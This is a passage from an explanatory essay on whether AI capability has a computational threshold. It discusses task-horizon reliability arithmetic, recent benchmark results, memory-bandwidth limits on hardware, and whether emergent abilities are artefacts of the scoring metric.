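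A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. If a model has a four-hour horizon and is equally likely to fail in any minute, it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 77 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to three and a half minutes. On a 40-hour task, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. The number of attempts needed depends on whether anyone can check the work along the way. If only the final result can be checked, the model needs about 1,000 attempts at the whole task on average, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the task, as pessimists predict. If the task divides into ten four-hour parts and someone can tell whether each part is right, the model needs an average of two attempts per part, or 20 in all.

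### Benchmarks that machines were failing

Some benchmarks were built to resist the methods that had beaten earlier ones. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. According to a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the questions may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but they can't account for most of the improvement.

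ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. That September, the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models. Part of a system's ability may therefore come from how software organises its memory, so a low score with one harness doesn't show that a task is beyond the model.

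These results are evidence against the expectation that language models would stall on new or difficult problems. They also give some reason to doubt van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that careful testing would expose the systems as decoys, since the tests' designers tried hard to prevent shallow success. But a benchmark covers only the tasks its designers thought of and could score. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported trying six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its general index of capabilities.

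*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement on difficult benchmarks required models that cost more to run, although the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. Both trends can continue for years whether or not general intelligence is tractable. Falling prices show that engineers are getting better at tasks of a fixed difficulty, while complexity theory is about how the computation required grows as the difficulty increases.

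### Whether physics gets in the way first

A threshold might exist but be out of reach because nobody can supply enough computation. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for finding ways to run large models on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that discussions of AGI often overlook the physical reality of computation. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he says that the movement of data through memory and the von Neumann bottleneck constrain progress.

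The bottleneck arises because ordinary computers store data in one place and process it in another. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but fetch only 5 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory. A model with 100 billion one-byte parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, which take 0.0002 seconds, but fetching the parameters takes 0.02 seconds. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle 99% of the time, and making them faster would barely speed up the model. Engineers can reduce this waste by using each fetched parameter to answer a hundred people at once, but that doesn't speed up a single long chain of thought, because each token depends on the one before.

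Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied with an essay. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it, leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that current models were trained on old hardware, so they don't yet reflect the effect of the newest clusters, which have more than 100,000 chips each.

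Fu is persuasive about the next few years, but raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, which no one expects to achieve, would multiply useful computation by five, equal to one year's growth at the recent rate. If the threshold is near Cotra's long-horizon estimate, such gains make little difference, and Dettmers's worry about hardware becomes serious. If it is near the lifetime estimate, today's chips may be enough. Dettmers's argument is about limits on the supply of computation, so on its own it can't establish that the supply will fall short of what general intelligence needs. It also can't show that general intelligence is physically impossible, since brains exist and the argument covers only machines people know how to manufacture.

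Dettmers doesn't deny that existing systems are useful. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes training a competitive programming agent with 32 chips, far fewer than large companies use. In another post, he says that an AI model wrote over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictated remarks. He also argues that even if agents could do everything, limited hardware would still force people to choose what the agents should work on.

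### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Fixed limits on hardware would matter most if ability appeared abruptly, since slightly less computation might then yield almost no ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected apparent examples. On some arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores rose sharply. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

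In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is p^10. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Counting correct digits instead would show steady improvement. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sharp jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, both of which are all-or-nothing or nearly so.

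This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even when the metric gave partial credit. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained on parity rules showed a similar jump, but they had improved internally before their answers did, so whether the change counts as sudden depends on what one measures.

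All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A program with one wrong line may be useless, and an employer may have no use for an agent that completes nine-tenths of a job but can't tell which tenth is missing. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make a large practical difference, and systems could become commercially valuable quite suddenly without any abrupt change in training. This economic threshold would depend on how much mistakes cost and how easily people can catch them, so it would differ from one job to another.

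METR's horizon removes some of this effect because it measures the length of tasks instead of the score on a fixed set. The result is a fairly smooth curve with no obvious point at which general intelligence begins. A threshold of a month's work, or about 167 hours, would be arbitrary, since two months would do as well. Reaching 167 hours from 16 would take 3.4 doublings, or about 15 months at METR's rate since 2023 and 10 months at its rate since 2024.

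To find a real threshold, researchers would need to see many different abilities change at about the same amount of computation, under several scoring methods, and preferably at a point someone had predicted. Physicists could predict the threshold for random 3-SAT because they had a theory of where solutions disappear. Neither Cotra's anchors nor METR's trend comes with a comparable theory of why ability should change at one amount of computation rather than another.
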